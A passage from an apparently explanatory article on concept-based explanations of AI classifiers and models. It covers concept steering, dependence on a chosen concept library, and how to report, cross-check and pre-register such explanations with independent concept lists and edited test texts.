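The concept names do have some connection to what the model writes. For 72 random concepts, the team pushed an early version of the model in each concept's direction as it wrote, and a language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when the team instead asked for the concept in the prompt. But the text became less fluent, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the team tried. The team added practice with these changes to a later stage of training.

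Models that share a fixed concept library give explanations in the same terms, but those explanations still depend on the library. Another team could follow the same steps with different documents or 40,000 clusters, and its models would give explanations in different terms. Guide Labs' scaling experiments used one library throughout, so they can't show which findings would hold with another. Finding out would require training similar models with two independently built libraries and comparing their predictions about edited texts. Guide Labs hopes that people will eventually be able to define and extend the vocabularies themselves, which would make explanations more useful to each person but harder to compare.

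### How to report a concept explanation

No single method removes all dependence on the list, but an analyst can combine methods and let readers check the result. To do that, readers need at least the whole list and where it came from, including the exact wording of each question, the prompts, the name and version of any language model, the scoring rules, the penalty, and the concepts tried and discarded. Even ordinary-looking instructions can shape the vocabulary. For example, a sample prompt for BC-LLM bans questions that join two properties, such as stomach pain or being female, and questions expected to agree or disagree with an existing one more than 95% of the time.

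The analyst should then explain the same classifier again with at least one independent list of concepts. Asking the same language model twice is a weak test, because both lists may omit the same thing. Lists from domain experts, a different language model and the classifier's internal activity are more likely to omit different things. For a fair test, each list should fit the classifier's outputs about equally well on new texts. The analyst should compare the outputs text by text, since averages can hide disagreements.

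Different lists have different weights, so the next step is to translate. The analyst can regress the scores on list B on the scores on list A. If this gives c_B ≈ M c_A, with good fit, the weights on list B imply weights of Mᵀθ_B on list A. For example, suppose list A contains food and service, with weights of 1.8 and 0.9. List B contains taste and hospitality, with weights of 1.7 and 0.4, and the regressions give

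$$\text{taste} \approx 0.9\,\text{food}, \qquad \text{hospitality} \approx 0.3\,\text{food} + 0.8\,\text{service}$$

List B then implies a weight of 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.65 on food and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 on service. The lists nearly agree about food but not about service. This translation is only a quick way to find possible disagreements, because it uses correlations in existing reviews. If people edit some reviews and score the new versions on both lists, the analyst can calculate what each explanation predicts for those edits.

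Running the classifier on those edited reviews shows which prediction is better. The table gives invented results, averaged over 50 edits of each kind.

| Edit | List A predicts | List B predicts | Classifier's actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add praise for the food | +1.8 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Add praise for the service | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Add a complaint about noise | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The finding about food survives, and list A is closer on service. If the effects of individual edits have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.08, small enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.3. As the last row shows, an analyst should also test some findings the lists agree on, because both lists may have left out the same confounder, or the same language model may have made the same scoring mistakes for both.

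The choice of edits can favour one list. An editor who works only from list A will mostly produce changes that list A describes well. A fairer set of edits draws on both lists and includes some that people request in their own words, such as "make the waiter sound friendlier". The editors shouldn't know what either explanation predicts. Someone else should check what changed in each text, because an edit meant to change only the description of the service may also make the whole review more cheerful.

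Someone can try many concept lists and report only the one that gives a convenient result. Suppose a company wants to show that its classifier ignores a writer's ethnicity, and each well-fitting list has a 10% chance of giving ethnicity almost no weight. If the company tries 20 independent lists, the chance that at least one gives the desired result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Publishing only that list would mislead readers even if every number were correct.

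The analyst should write down the rules before fitting anything: how many concept lists to try, how well each must fit, which edits to test, how large a disagreement must be to count, and which list will be the main one. The published results should cover every list that met the standard for fit, including those with unwelcome results. If a new concept is needed later, the analyst can add it, say when and why, and test the revised explanation on edits that did not influence that decision.
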